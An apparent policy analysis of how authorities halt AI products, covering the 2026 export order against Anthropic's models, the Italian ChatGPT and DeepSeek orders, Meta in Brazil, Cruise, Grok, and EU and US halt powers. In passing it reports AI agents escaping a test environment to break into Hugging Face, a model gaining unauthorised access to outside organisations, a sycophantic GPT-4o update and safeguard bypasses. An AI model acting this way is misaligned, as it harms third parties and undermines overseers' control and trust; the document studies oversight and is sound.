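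The order also had no time limit or required review. It applied "until further notice", and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that it would stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter. The halt was short because both sides wanted it to be. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Rozenshtein pointed out that the government risked shaking confidence in the whole American AI industry. A smaller developer with fewer customers and no plans to go public might have waited much longer.

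People who saw the letter reported no procedure for contesting it. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the application would go to the department that had issued the order, and the letter called for "individually validated" licences, which suit individual shipments of goods better than a service with millions of users. The company chose to negotiate instead, and its officials spoke to the government almost every day. These talks gave it a hearing of sorts, but only after the models were offline and with no independent person to decide who was right.

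## Other halts of AI products: ChatGPT in Italy, Meta in Brazil, Cruise, Grok

Three years before the order against Anthropic, Italy's data-protection authority halted ChatGPT, also without hearing the company first. It published a list of conditions twelve days later, and Italians could use ChatGPT again within a month. Authorities in Brazil, California, Indonesia and Malaysia have since halted AI products over personal data, sexualised pictures and, in California, a robotaxi that had dragged a woman along the street. None of these authorities was trying to contain the kind of hacking ability that worried American officials in June 2026.

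### ChatGPT in Italy: a halt over personal data

On March 20, 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other users' conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry. On March 30 its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, effective on receipt of the order. OpenAI then blocked access from Italy.

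The Garante used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit how a company processes personal data. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what people type, so the limit amounted to a ban on the service.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on it, gave out inaccurate information about real people, and did not check that users were at least 13, the minimum age in its own terms. All four problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. The bug, which OpenAI had already fixed, was not one of the grounds.

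That makes the urgency hard to see. Carlo Blengino complained on a mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic of Turin that the president had acted alone, supposedly because the matter could not wait for the board, but had given no reasons for the hurry (quoted in Benedetto, 2023). The board had four members and could presumably have met within a few days. The best defence of acting sooner is that 1.8 million Italians were using ChatGPT every month and OpenAI was collecting more data every day, but it had been doing so all winter.

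Italian procedure did limit what the president could do alone. According to Il Foglio (2023), his order would lapse unless the full board confirmed it within a month. The board heard from OpenAI's managers by video on April 5, six days into the halt, and the company wrote asking it to lift the order before the board confirmed it on April 8.

### Nine conditions, seven of them before the return

The board set out what OpenAI had to do in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), its order of April 11. OpenAI had until April 30 to meet seven conditions:

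- publish a notice explaining how it trains its models on personal data;
- let people in Italy object to this, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
- let them correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- show users the notice before they signed up or logged back in;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", which a company must weigh against people's rights;
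- give users an easy way to keep their conversations out of training;
- ask users their age and turn away those who were too young.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for real age checks by May 31. The checks had to be in use from the end of September.

The halt would end as soon as OpenAI had met the first seven demands, without another decision by the board. On April 28 the company wrote that it had done so, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023) reported that Italians had access again that day, 29 days after the order. The authority did not have to inspect anything first, and it could check most of the changes by opening the website.

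Some of the conditions required little of OpenAI. According to The Next Web (2023), the company said that correcting inaccurate information was "technically impossible" and offered deletion instead, which the order allowed. Its age gate required a date of birth, blocked anyone under 13, and required users aged 13 to 17 to confirm parental consent. A child could get through by entering a false date, but the board had asked only for a check of users' declared age.

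### A fine, and a court that annulled it

OpenAI did worse on the conditions due after ChatGPT's return. Its information campaign consisted of a newspaper interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, advertisements in two papers on a single day, a web page and a proposal for a video. The board had ordered a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance, but OpenAI had not consulted it. The two sides exchanged letters until late June without settling the matter. In September, OpenAI told the authority that it would check ages through Yoti, an outside company that estimates age from a selfie or checks an identity document.

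The authority had reserved the right to halt ChatGPT again, but a missing radio campaign would have been a weak reason to cut off almost two million people. It instead fined OpenAI €15 million, about 18 months after the campaign was due. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) attributes €5.68 million of the fine to the failed campaign and €9 million to the missing legal basis, poor information and lack of age checks before the halt. The remaining €320,000, about 2% of the total, was for not telling the Italian authority about the bug that had set off the halt. This part was small because the authority rated the breach as minor and put the number of Italians possibly affected at 440.

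The authority also acknowledged that the problem of inaccurate answers was far from solved. It treated the problem as a continuing violation and referred it to Ireland's data-protection authority, because OpenAI's European base was now in Ireland. One of the four grounds for the halt was still unresolved a year and a half after the halt ended.

In March 2026 Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the fine. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its EU base leads on cross-border cases, and the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as that base on February 15, 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that any case still open on that date had to go to Ireland, including the parts about violations that had ended. She did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections,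 so the court did not decide whether the company had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written before the court published its reasons, wrongly treats the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision.

The lawsuit concerned only the fine and a second, six-month campaign that the authority had ordered with it, so the judge did not review the 2023 halt. She noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when it must act urgently to protect people's rights. Italy may have lost the power to fine OpenAI for the launch of ChatGPT but kept the power to halt the service in an emergency.

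The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the halt with the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age gate, all added within weeks. That seems fair, since OpenAI introduced them to meet the April deadline. The Forum also counts the fine that followed as the only final GDPR decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period, but that decision no longer exists.

### DeepSeek: a company that denied the authority's power

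Within four days of the order, OpenAI offered to cooperate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not cooperate. In January 2025, days after its R1 model came out, the Garante asked how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

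On January 30, the authority found that DeepSeek's app was gone but registered users could still log in on the website. The board ordered an immediate halt the same day, two days after its first letter. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so a company cannot escape it just by saying it does not operate there. The violations listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) include an English-only privacy policy that did not give a legal basis for each use of data, storage of the data in China, and the lack of a representative in the EU.

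The Garante called the limit "definitive" but also urgent and pending the completion of its inquiry, which is confusing because a definitive measure normally comes at the end. The order had no time limit and didn't state what DeepSeek had to do to have it lifted. DeepSeek could have guessed at the conditions from the list of violations, and could have translated a privacy policy and appointed a representative fairly quickly. It is much less clear how it would have had to change its storage in China. The Garante may have seen little point in writing conditions for a company that denied it had to meet any.

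The halt also did not stop the service. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could still use it and that the website still worked. The authority wrote to an association of internet providers but could not require them to block DeepSeek, because Italian law allows such blocks for pirated football and illegal betting but not for privacy violations. An order about DeepSeek's own data processing also could not affect people who had downloaded R1, an open-weight model, and ran it themselves.

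Sources disagree on whether the halt is still in force. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* reports that the service came back after DeepSeek took corrective measures and made commitments on data protection. In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as continuing and DeepSeek as effectively excluded from Italy. That exclusion is doubtful, because DeepSeek would have little reason to adapt its chatbot for Italy if it had no users there. According to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), DeepSeek had just settled a separate case with Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers. It promised warnings in Italian that its chatbot can make things up, staff workshops on Italian consumer law and a progress report within 120 days, with a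 fine of up to €10 million if it failed to comply. DeepSeek probably cooperated with the competition authority because it was asked for clearer warnings, which are easy to add, and not for a change in where it keeps its data.

### Meta in Brazil: 59 days for a compliance plan

Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, used a similar power against Meta before any harm had become visible. In late June 2024, Meta's new privacy policy took effect, allowing it to train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts. On July 2 the ANPD suspended that part of the policy through a "preventive measure". It cited the risk of serious damage that would be hard to repair, an inadequate legal basis, poor information for users, obstacles to opting out, and the use of children's data. The order covered training, so Brazilians could still use Facebook and Instagram, but Meta also switched off some generative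 AI features in Brazil in July.

Meta complied because it wanted to offer its AI products in one of its largest markets and needed the authority's goodwill to do so. The authority had threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, but Meta earns that much in a few seconds, so the fine can hardly explain its decision.

On August 30, after 59 days, the ANPD lifted the suspension in return for a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler form for objecting, wait 30 days after the notices before using the data, and exclude the data of people under 18. Users could see whether a notice arrived and whether the form worked, but only Meta, or an inspector with access to its systems, could establish whether it had kept teenagers' posts out of its training data. Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October.

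Ireland's authority got a longer pause from Meta over the same practice without issuing an order. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta agreed in June 2024 to stop its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on what its models could reveal. The Irish authority was tougher with X, Elon Musk's social network, and in August 2024 asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. The threat of an order was enough to get X to agree to stop permanently, as it was in the case of the gene therapy Elevidys.

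### Cruise: a quick repair and a lost permit

The Cruise case involved physical danger, which makes it the closest of these halts to an aircraft grounding. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while trying to pull over.

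California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already told Cruise in August to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. On October 24 it suspended the company's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, effective immediately, mainly because it found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop when they met the day after the accident, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired later concluded that the company had tried to play the full recording over a poor internet connection, and that its staff had not mentioned the dragging.

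During the suspension, Cruise could still test with a human at the wheel, so it could work on a repair. The DMV listed the steps Cruise had to complete for reinstatement but set no time limit, and the DMV would decide whether Cruise had completed them.

Cruise repaired its software quickly but did not regain its California permits. Two days after the order, it stopped driverless operations across the United States, and in November 2023 it recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software behaved after a collision. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month, 413 days into the suspension, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

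An authority can test a software update, but it also has to trust what the company reports about the next accident, and an update can't restore that trust. GM might have closed an expensive, loss-making business anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the halt contributed, though a company is much easier to close when its product earns nothing for a year.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia: back on a promise

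Around New Year 2026, people on X used Grok to make sexualised versions of photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on January 10 under its rules on prohibited online content. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it a day later, after judging from X's replies to its notices that the company relied too heavily on users to report abusive pictures. Both authorities could make internet providers cut off access, a power Italy's authority lacked against DeepSeek. Users can still get around such a block with a virtual private network.

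Both governments wanted safeguards that would prevent such pictures, but neither published a detailed list of conditions. X limited who could make images and announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in countries where that is illegal. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after 12 days, when its regulator was satisfied that X had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after 22 days, based on a letter in which X described its measures. The ministry called the return conditional and said it would block Grok again if X broke its commitments.

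X kept its undertakings only in part, at least outside Indonesia and Malaysia. When Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok in January, after X had announced its limits, it still often made sexualised pictures of their colleagues, even when told that the person had not consented. The tests show that X's announcement was poor evidence of how Grok behaved, but they do not show what it did for users in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur, where X may have applied stricter filters.

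### What the halts have in common

| Case | Main concern | Days halted | What ended the halt | Who checked | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Personal data, children | 29 | Seven published conditions | OpenAI reported; changes visible on its website | Later campaign condition not met; court annulled the fine |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Personal data | Disputed | No conditions set | The authority found the website still working | Service stayed reachable |
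| Meta AI training, Brazil, 2024 | Personal data, children | 59 | Compliance plan | The authority approved the plan | Meta launched its assistant in October 2024 |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Injury, withheld information | 413, until GM gave up | Never lifted | The DMV was to judge | GM closed the robotaxi business |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Sexualised images | 22 | Letter from X | The ministry, after the return | Tests elsewhere found similar images |
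| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Sexualised images | 12 | New safeguards | The regulator, before the return | Same |

The short halts ended when a company changed something an official could see, or promised to. That works for a missing privacy notice, because anyone can check the page. But skilled testers need days to find out whether a model will still help someone break into a power company, and an attacker might still succeed if they fail. The June 2026 halt ended only after CAISI had tested Anthropic's new safeguards. Italy and Brazil did not need that kind of test for most of their conditions.

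A mistake about dangerous capabilities would also do more harm. If Meta's opt-out form had not worked, the ANPD could have suspended training again, and the harm before then would have been real but limited. An official who wrongly accepts a developer's assurances about a hacking tool may discover the mistake when someone uses the tool in an attack. Cruise is the better precedent for such cases. The authority there refused to rely on the company's assurances, and the halt never ended.

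*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorts the responses reported in thousands of press articles on AI incidents, including restrictions on products and legal action by regulators. It records what companies and authorities announced, but does not check whether anyone carried it out or whether it reduced the harm.

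## Who can halt a frontier model today, and how fast

The European Union has had the power to make a company withdraw a general-purpose AI model since August 2026, but does not appear to have used it. The United States has no law written for this purpose, yet it forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline a day after a cabinet member heard about the problem. Neither has a clear power to stop a model that a company is only testing internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

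### Four steps to a halt

Someone has to notice the danger (detection) and tell an authority that can act on it (report). The authority then has to order a halt (decision), and the company has to cut off users' access to the model (execution).

In June 2026, all four steps were complete less than four days after Fable 5's release, but the report step was quick only by luck. Amazon's chief executive happened to be on a call with officials, and no rule required him or Anthropic to tell them about the bypass.

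Execution takes hours for a hosted model and can never be complete for an open-weight one.

Detection is the hardest step to speed up by law, because a reporting deadline starts only when a company knows that something has happened. An authority can also look for dangers itself if it has the staff. In the European Commission, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

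### How soon a company must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Most of them have signed a Code of Practice that gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

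Article 73 of the Act sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system for the authorities. According to AI CERTs, a training company, the deadlines are two days for a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious outcomes. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

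That seven-day limit is the closest the Act comes to a deadline for ordering a halt, but it will have little effect for some time. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even after those dates, a general chatbot will not normally count as a high-risk system.

In the United States, state laws set the reporting deadlines. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law lets the state halt a model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that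 it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

These rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. If a researcher finds a serious jailbreak before anyone has misused it, usually nobody has to report it. Anthropic promised in June to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks, but that commitment came out of its negotiations over the export order and does not bind other companies.

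### The European Union: requests, dialogue and interim orders

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new model helps amateurs break into hospital networks. It would start by asking the developer for documents. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it could then consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and test the model itself or have independent experts do so. It could hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding access to the model, and another before asking for a remedy. If the developer promised to fix the problem, the Commission could make the promise binding and close the case. Otherwise, it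 could ask the developer to withdraw the model.

The Commission has no deadline for any of this. Article 93 also does not require it to say how long a withdrawal will last or what would end it, so a developer would depend on the Commission to include a condition for lifting the withdrawal.

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", whereas a withdrawal or recall just has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would let the Commission take a model off the market with less evidence than it needs to demand better safeguards. A court would probably reject that reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but a company cannot be sure until a court rules on it.

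In its answers to common questions, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. That approach works much better for a developer with poor paperwork than for a model that is already helping attackers.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the European Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must find an infringement at first sight and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This test is easier to meet than the one in competition law because the damage does not have to be irreparable. The order also needs no end date, unlike one in competition law. But the Commission may issue it only "before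 opening proceedings" that could lead to a fine. Read literally, this means the Commission would lose the power as soon as it opened a formal case.

The legal basis for the shortcut is open to challenge. The regulation's stated subject is evaluations and fining procedures. When the Commission consulted on a draft, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, objected that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, not against the models inside them. An implementing regulation cannot create powers that the underlying law does not contain. CCIA Europe also complained that companies would have no right to be heard, and that an order could be unworkable for open-source models. The Commission kept the power. CCIA Europe has an obvious interest in a weaker regulator, but its argument about the legal basis is serious, and a developer that received an order would almost certainly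 challenge it in court. A judge suspended the IMS Health order within months because the Commission's legal case looked doubtful.

### Halting the chatbot instead of the model

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a finished product built on a model. Claude Fable 5's weights are a model, and the Claude app is a system. The procedure in *Article 79* of the Act applies to systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

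A national authority first evaluates the system, with no time limit. If the system breaks the rules, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the other countries. While the restriction or ban applies, their authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright.

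The Digital Omnibus changed who enforces the Act against the best-known chatbots. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone now enforces it against most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and against systems that form part of the largest online platforms. The Office has the same powers over these systems as a national product-safety authority, including the power to inspect, and can penalize a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it ignores a corrective order.

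This gives the AI Office a firmer legal basis for halting ChatGPT or the Claude app than for halting the models behind them, because the new powers come from the Parliament and the Council rather than from an implementing regulation. The new powers do not cover apps that other companies build on the same models. National authorities usually oversee those.

The change also makes it harder for one country to act first, as Italy did against ChatGPT and Meta. A national authority that suspects a chatbot of breaking the AI Act must now ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months just to say whether it will act. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could still halt a chatbot over personal data, because the GDPR leaves national authorities their emergency powers.

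### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On September 11, after journalists asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

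In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission does not appear to have gone beyond requests by early December, about four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

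### The United States: no statute, and one very fast halt

The executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government testing of new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that section 3(c) denies any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". It also notes that the order calls for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a compulsory system would need too.

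Ten days later the Commerce Department halted Anthropic's models with an export-control letter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next frontier release. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

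OpenAI agreed to that 12-day delay, so it was not a halt, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the system voluntary "in name only", and the law firm HSF Kramer warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. OpenAI might have accepted a short preview anyway, since its model also had strong cyber abilities, but the letter to Anthropic probably influenced its decision.

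The administration reportedly finished the rules for its testing framework in early August but did not publish them. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about them. Developers therefore cannot look up what would lead officials to ask for a delay or order a halt. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration did not seem to know what standards a company would have to meet before officials were comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

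The other way to force a halt is through the courts. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Before trial, a judge can issue a preliminary injunction after weighing how likely the state is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. If the government will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company.

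An injunction can also cover much more than sales, including how a company tests its models. But a judge can't act until somebody sues, and California filed almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A state with its evidence ready could ask for a temporary restraining order within days.

### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain has no law specifically for halting a dangerous model. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. The closest power to a halt is in the Online Safety Act, which lets the regulator Ofcom ask a court to make internet providers block a service, if necessary by an interim order. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry order a company to stop or correct a violation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let the authorities suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation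 or the violation is serious. China also requires a security assessment and registration before many public chatbots launch, so officials can often stop a product earlier. In all three countries the authority can act only if a rule has been broken, and a model's unexpected skill at hacking may not break one.

| Power | What it reaches | What the authority must show | Known use on a frontier model for dangerous abilities |
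|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 request | General-purpose models on the EU market | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | None |
| EU, interim order | The same models, before fining proceedings open | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | None |
| EU, Article 79 procedure | AI systems such as chatbots | A breach that the company has not corrected in time | None |
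| US, export-control letter | Access by foreign nationals | An "unacceptable risk" of use by certain foreign military intelligence services | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| US, court injunction | Whatever the judge orders, including internal use | A probable win, and greater harm without the order | None |

### GPT-4o in April 2025: four days without a regulator

A company that handles every step of a rollback itself can finish within days. OpenAI, for example, restored the old version of GPT-4o about four days after it finished releasing a sycophantic update.

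Detection could have been faster. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off" before the release, but it went ahead because its automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Heeding the testers would have saved four days, more than any reporting rule could have.

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to change its own product, so there was no report step. An authority would have struggled to act as fast. Under Article 79 alone, a company can have 15 working days to correct a fault after the authority has finished its evaluation. It is also unclear which rule the update broke. Flattery can harm a vulnerable user, but a regulator would have needed weeks to show that the update had done so.

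OpenAI also had good reasons to act. Users were mocking the update in public, the previous version was ready, and going back to it had little downside for the company. A developer may take much longer to decide if its model is popular because of the dangerous feature or if it has no earlier version to restore.

Companies' own rules give little assurance about how they would decide to halt a model. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development and did not make clear who had the final say, so an outsider could not have used them to predict when a company would stop. The scores measure what companies had written down by 2025. A company could behave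 better than its document, and some have since revised theirs.

### Hugging Face in July 2026: nothing on the market to halt

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identified one of the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released.

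Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents in time. An outside authority could at most have ordered it afterwards to suspend similar tests until it had shown it could contain them. An order to stop supplying GPT-5.6 to the public would not have helped, because OpenAI could have continued its evaluations. The order would also have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the attack.

Existing powers are poorly suited to such an order. The EU can withdraw or recall a model only if it is on the market. The Commission might instead ask a developer to reduce the risk from its tests, but the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The June export-control letter did apply inside Anthropic, because it covered the company's foreign employees, but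 it would have let an American engineer keep running the same model on the same tests.

California law goes a little further, requiring large developers to publish how they manage risks from models they use internally and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. But a loss of control is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified on that ground. An injunction could apply directly to internal tests, so California's lawsuit matters more for this kind of danger than the export order did.

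### Proposals for a statutory power

On July 23, days after OpenAI's disclosure of a cyber incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that Moran had already proposed a separate bill on incident reports in June, and that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced the broader FRONTIER AI Act.

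The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set deadlines for part of the process. A developer would have 15 days to report an incident. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could then order a proportionate response, from suspending one account to shutting the model down. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

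The bill sets no deadline for the secretary's decision, and 15 days is a long time to wait for a report if a model is out of control. More seriously, the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted its introduction. It counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. Government lawyers could reply that testing stops being structured once the agents have left the test environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment supports that argument, but the bill does not define structured testing. The published draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI's disclosure, which probably explains the possible gap in coverage. Congress could fix this by limiting the exception to events that stay inside the test environment.

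The bill would not have covered Fable 5's bypass either, because it requires the secretary to find that an incident has occurred, such as a model concealing its actions from its monitors or causing at least ten deaths. In June the model had given researchers answers that its safeguards should have blocked, but nobody had reported any harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 10, two days before the government halted the company's models. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release if independent testing shows unacceptable risk. The power would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research automated enough to worsen the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

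Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeat violations.

The greatest benefit of compulsory testing is probably that many dangers would be detected before release. The government would still need a power to halt models quickly afterwards. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days, despite all the testing before its release. The summary says little about halts after release, such as how quickly the government would have to decide or what would end one.

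Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its lead. The thresholds partly address this criticism, since start-ups below them would be exempt. Large rivals would face the same rules as Anthropic, but Anthropic already does much of the testing and could influence the standards. The thresholds would also allow a smaller company to release a dangerous model outside the rules.

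Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter essay that opposes licensing, sees the June halt as a possible step towards what Anthropic wanted. It warns that unexplained halts will make companies delay useful models, and that every model has flaws that need patching. But it wants Congress to pass a law with clear standards and open procedures, under civilian control. The essay and Amodei therefore agree that officials should not improvise, and disagree mainly about whether a model should need approval before release.

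A more basic objection is about who would hold the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* said the catch in the Kill Switch Act was that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a new model. A legal power to halt models would give an official another way to do both.

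But the government halted two models in June without any such law, so rejecting one would leave officials with that power and no limits written for AI. A new law would constrain them only if it also governed the older powers. Otherwise, a commerce secretary who could not meet its standard could send another export letter. The Kill Switch Act's appeal provisions would not apply to an export order. The Center for American Progress therefore wants any restriction on a model, under whatever authority, to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn it.

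## Due process: what a company is owed before and after a halt

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking liberty or property "without due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. Officials must normally tell a company what they intend to do and why, and hear its answer, before a decision takes effect. In June 2026 Anthropic instead got a 90-minute ultimatum by phone. This may have been lawful, because the Supreme Court has let officials act first in emergencies for more than a century, but it has been stricter about what they owe a company afterwards.

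### When officials may act first

Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process officials owe. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and he argued that they should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things: how much he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake and how much a hearing would help, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government. It ruled against him, partly because written medical reports are usually reliable and he could get a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

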